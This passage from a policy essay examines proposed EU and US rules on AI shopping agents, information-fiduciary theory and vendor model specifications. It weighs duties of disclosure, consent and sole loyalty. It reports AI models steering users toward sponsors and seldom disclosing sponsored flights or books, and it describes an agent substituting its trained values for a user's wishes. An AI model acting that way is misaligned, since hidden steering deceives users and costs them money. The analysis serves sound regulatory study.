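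An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore book a room while its user was asleep, but one funded by commissions would have to wait until morning for the user's approval. The proposal's best feature is that a conflict of interest would put a vendor at a commercial disadvantage, because people use agents largely to avoid approving things themselves.

The rule does less to protect the user's choice. A user could learn that hotel B pays the vendor, approve the booking and never hear of hotel A. If most hotels pay commissions, users will see the warning so often that they stop reading it. A household that makes 100 purchases a year, 80 of them from merchants that pay the vendor, would have to respond to 80 warnings.

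In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticizes a part of the proposal that would let companies leave addictive features on as long as users could turn them off. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, the consent requests that people click away. The agent rule is a separate part of the proposal, but it could fail in the same way. Article 26 also doesn't cover financial services, where a single biased choice can cost far more than a bad hotel.

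In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of experts' reactions (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch says the rules for shopping agents are especially important and fill a gap. He has reason to welcome them, since he had urged the European Commission a year earlier to include AI agents in the Digital Fairness Act (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well from AI agents.

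Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, will now discuss the proposal. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law takes effect. Busch and colleagues' collection cites a timetable that would make the whole act binding by 2030 at the latest.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. Under the draft, agents would act "with a duty of loyalty to their user" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that providers would have to avoid self-dealing, follow users' instructions and keep auditable records in real time, and that no contract could waive these duties. A breach would count as a violation of an FTC rule and could lead to a penalty for each user affected.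 This would remove one of the main weaknesses in current US law.

FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes the June draft as forbidding self-dealing "against a user's financial accounts". That wording would cover an agent that drained an account through needless fees, but perhaps not one that chose a slightly worse hotel for the commission.

The bill may also set a lower standard for an agent that a large platform runs itself. According to an analysis by Goodman, of Rutgers University, cited in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*, such an agent would owe the consumer a duty of care. That duty concerns competence, so an agent could meet it by researching every hotel thoroughly and still pick the one that paid the platform the most. The bill was before a Senate committee in Davis Wright Tremaine's latest account.

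### Information fiduciaries and the shareholder objection

The idea of requiring technology companies to be loyal to their users is older than AI agents. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compared online companies with doctors and lawyers. People give all of them sensitive information, can't easily check what they do with it and have to trust them. Balkin concluded that online companies should owe their users a duty not to betray that trust. This duty would be lighter than a doctor's, and the companies could still sell advertising.

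Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that because directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, a duty to users would divide the directors' loyalty whenever profit and users' interests conflicted. They doubted that a business built on targeted advertising could be loyal in any strong sense, and feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from structural reforms, such as breaking up dominant companies.

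Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. This is convincing, because hotel directors do not betray their shareholders when they pay for fire exits that the law requires.

The objection is stronger when loyalty is voluntary. A vendor's directors may turn down commissions to protect its reputation, but investors who want the money can push to replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic are *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not users, can sue to enforce that balance.

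Khan and Pozen's doubts about business models are harder to answer. If a loyalty rule allows commissions, somebody has to check whether they affect each of thousands of choices, which is much harder than enforcing a ban on them.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a broader duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would bar companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. For an AI agent, this would cover how it presents choices as well as how it handles personal data. But "best interests" is vague, and a vendor could always argue that its agent's recommendation met the standard by citing some benefit to the user, such as a better breakfast.

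*AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner, applies the idea to AI systems. A system is loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and prioritises its users' interests. Treating loyalty as a matter of degree would help auditors compare products. Aguirre and his colleagues also expect loyal products to have a competitive advantage. That advantage depends on users recognising loyalty, but most people in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not notice that their chatbot was promoting sponsored books.

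The Loyal Agents project, run by Stanford and Consumer Reports, has started to turn legal duties into tests. Its *Loyal Agent Evals* uses 47 scenarios and an AI judge. Some duties can conflict. For example, an agent that takes an extra step to finish a job may be carrying out the user's wishes faithfully or exceeding its instructions.

According to the project, its pass rates apply only to those 47 scenarios. It tested a stand-in for the agents it intends to build and has not measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs. An agent could pass every scenario and still steer users by three percentage points, a bias that takes thousands of choices to detect.

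### The rules that vendors write for their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies' models should behave. Both generally give the business that builds a product on the model more authority than the person using it. A travel site's instruction to favour its partners can therefore outrank a traveller's request for the best hotel, within limits that the model's developer sets.

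OpenAI and Anthropic set fairly strict limits on how far their models may favor their developers' interests. Versions of the *Model Spec* from 2025 forbid the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude may consider harm to Anthropic but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when advising people.

Businesses that use the models have more freedom. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* quotes a *Model Spec* example in which the model is "an agent for Acme store" and a user's request conflicts with the store's wishes. A customer can see that this assistant works for the store, but a travel assistant that looks independent is a harder case. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses restrict Claude's help but not turn it against users' basic interests. Whether that rules out recommending a flight that costs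 $700 more is a matter of interpretation.

Users cannot enforce either document directly. Each company uses its document to train its models, decides whether the results are good enough and can rewrite the text. A regulator might treat a published rule as a deceptive promise if the company knew that its models broke it.

Training a model on such rules also does not guarantee that it will disclose commissions. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus seldom disclosed that a flight they mentioned was sponsored.

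### Three possible duties

Proposals for a duty of loyalty range from requiring honesty about conflicts of interest to banning them. The table applies three versions of the duty to the hotel booking and to Google's alleged second bid. In the auction, two clients of one buying tool value an impression at CPMs of $5 and $4, and the best outside bid is $2.

| Duty | Hotel booking | Second bid |
|---|---|---|
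| Honesty about conflicts | The agent may book hotel B if it tells the user what each hotel pays | The tool may enter both bids if it tells advertisers that this can raise their price and its owner's fee |
| No steering without consent | The agent books hotel A unless the user agrees to B | The tool enters one bid unless the $5 client agrees to the other |
| Sole loyalty to the user | The vendor takes no commission or passes it all to the user | The tool's owner may not profit from the auction or represent the publisher |

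Honesty is the least expensive of these duties and the easiest for a small vendor to meet. It would have helped Google's customers, who could not object to practices they did not know about. But an advertiser that knew about the second bid would still have paid $4.01 instead of $2.01, unless it could move to another tool. Honesty also does little for a traveller who has already told the agent to book. In experiments, some human advisers gave worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest.

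A ban on steering without consent protects users who never read the disclosure. Under such a ban, the agent must make the choice it would have made if the vendor had nothing to gain. The Justice Department alleges that Google Ads entered only one bid on exchanges Google did not own, which provides that comparison for the second bid.

The ban also allows a fair bargain, such as a $5 refund that makes hotel B the better choice for the user. The vendor would still have a motive to cheat, so somebody would have to audit its agent. The duty would also have to cover searching and bargaining, or the agent could comply by never finding hotel A.

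Sole loyalty removes much of that motive and is simpler to check, but it would end agents that are free to users because commissions fund them. It also needs a limit on how much work the agent must do, because a user who pays $2 a month cannot expect it to search forever. Applied to Google, sole loyalty would have amounted to a break-up, because no company can be solely loyal to an advertiser who wants a low price while representing the publisher who wants a high one. Judge Brinkema declined to order a sale as a remedy for harm to competition, and a court would probably be at least as reluctant to order one under the law of agency.

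The ban on steering without consent is the best minimum for any agent that can spend a user's money. It addresses the harm directly, and it also requires vendors to be honest about their conflict of interest, because consent is worthless without that honesty. Sole loyalty to the user is a reasonable standard for vendors that advertise independence, and for purchases such as insurance or investments, where one biased choice can cost thousands of dollars.

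All three duties become more complicated when an agent serves many users. For example, two travellers may want the last room in hotel A. Under the Restatement, an agent who represents both sides of a deal must tell each side that it also represents the other, and must treat both fairly. A vendor could extend that principle to competing users by publishing a neutral rule, such as first come, first served.

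Entering only one bid in the auction saves the $5 client money at the publisher's expense. This is ordinary representation when a small buying tool does it, but if one company represented most buyers and never let them bid against each other, publishers could reasonably complain that it was running a buyers' cartel.

### Loyalty and other people

A loyal agent still has to obey the law and deal honestly with others. It may keep its user's top price secret, but it may not lie, for example by inventing a death in the family to get a bereavement fare. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests.

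*AI Agents and the Law* would make an exception to loyalty only for illegal acts. In one of its examples, an agent chooses a supplier because the supplier is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent learned in training. The user did not ask for this and loses some benefit. The developer's priorities have replaced the user's, although this is not steering because nobody paid for the choice.

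The exception is too narrow. Human agents may refuse work they find objectionable, and a vendor should likewise be able to refuse lawful but harmful purchases. It should have to announce the refusal, though, because a user whose agent silently leaves out certain suppliers will think it has searched the whole market and won't know to look elsewhere.

### Consent, proof and penalties

A user could give consent through a standing instruction, such as "You may choose a hotel that pays you if I get half the commission and lose no more than $5 in value." This would avoid the vagueness of consent buried in terms of service and the tedium of approving every purchase. The instruction describes a specific type of transaction, as the Restatement requires, and an auditor can check whether the agent followed it. The user should be able to withdraw it at any time. The default should be no consent, since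 most people never change their settings.

The main weakness of any duty that depends on why the agent chose something is that a breach is hard to prove, because users see few of the agent's choices and none of the vendor's calculations. The rule against secret profits could avoid this problem. A user would have to show that the vendor took an undisclosed commission, but not that the commission changed the booking. The vendor would then have to prove that the user gave informed consent. It would need good records to do so, which would give it a reason to keep a decision log.

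The same rule against secret profits also changes how much the vendor has to pay. The user who gets hotel B instead of A loses $4, and hardly anybody sues for $4. Under the rule, the vendor would owe the whole $14 commission. Over a million such bookings, users would lose $4 million and the vendor would gain an extra $12 million, so compensating users only for their losses would leave the vendor with $8 million of that gain.

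Even repaying the whole gain is not enough if regulators rarely catch the vendor. Steering stops being profitable only when

penalty > gain / probability of being caught

If steering one booking earns the vendor $12 and regulators catch one case in 20, the penalty must exceed $240 per steered booking to make steering unprofitable, or $240 million for a million bookings.

The fines proposed in Europe could reach that level for a large company. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the European Commission could impose up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements, which would be $600 million for a vendor with $10 billion in sales. The limit works less well for smaller vendors that make most of their money from steering. A company with $50 million in sales could earn $5 million from steered bookings, but its maximum fine would be $3 million. In such a case, the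 US bill would also let the FTC deregister the vendor, which would cut its agent off from the interfaces that the bill would require large platforms to provide.
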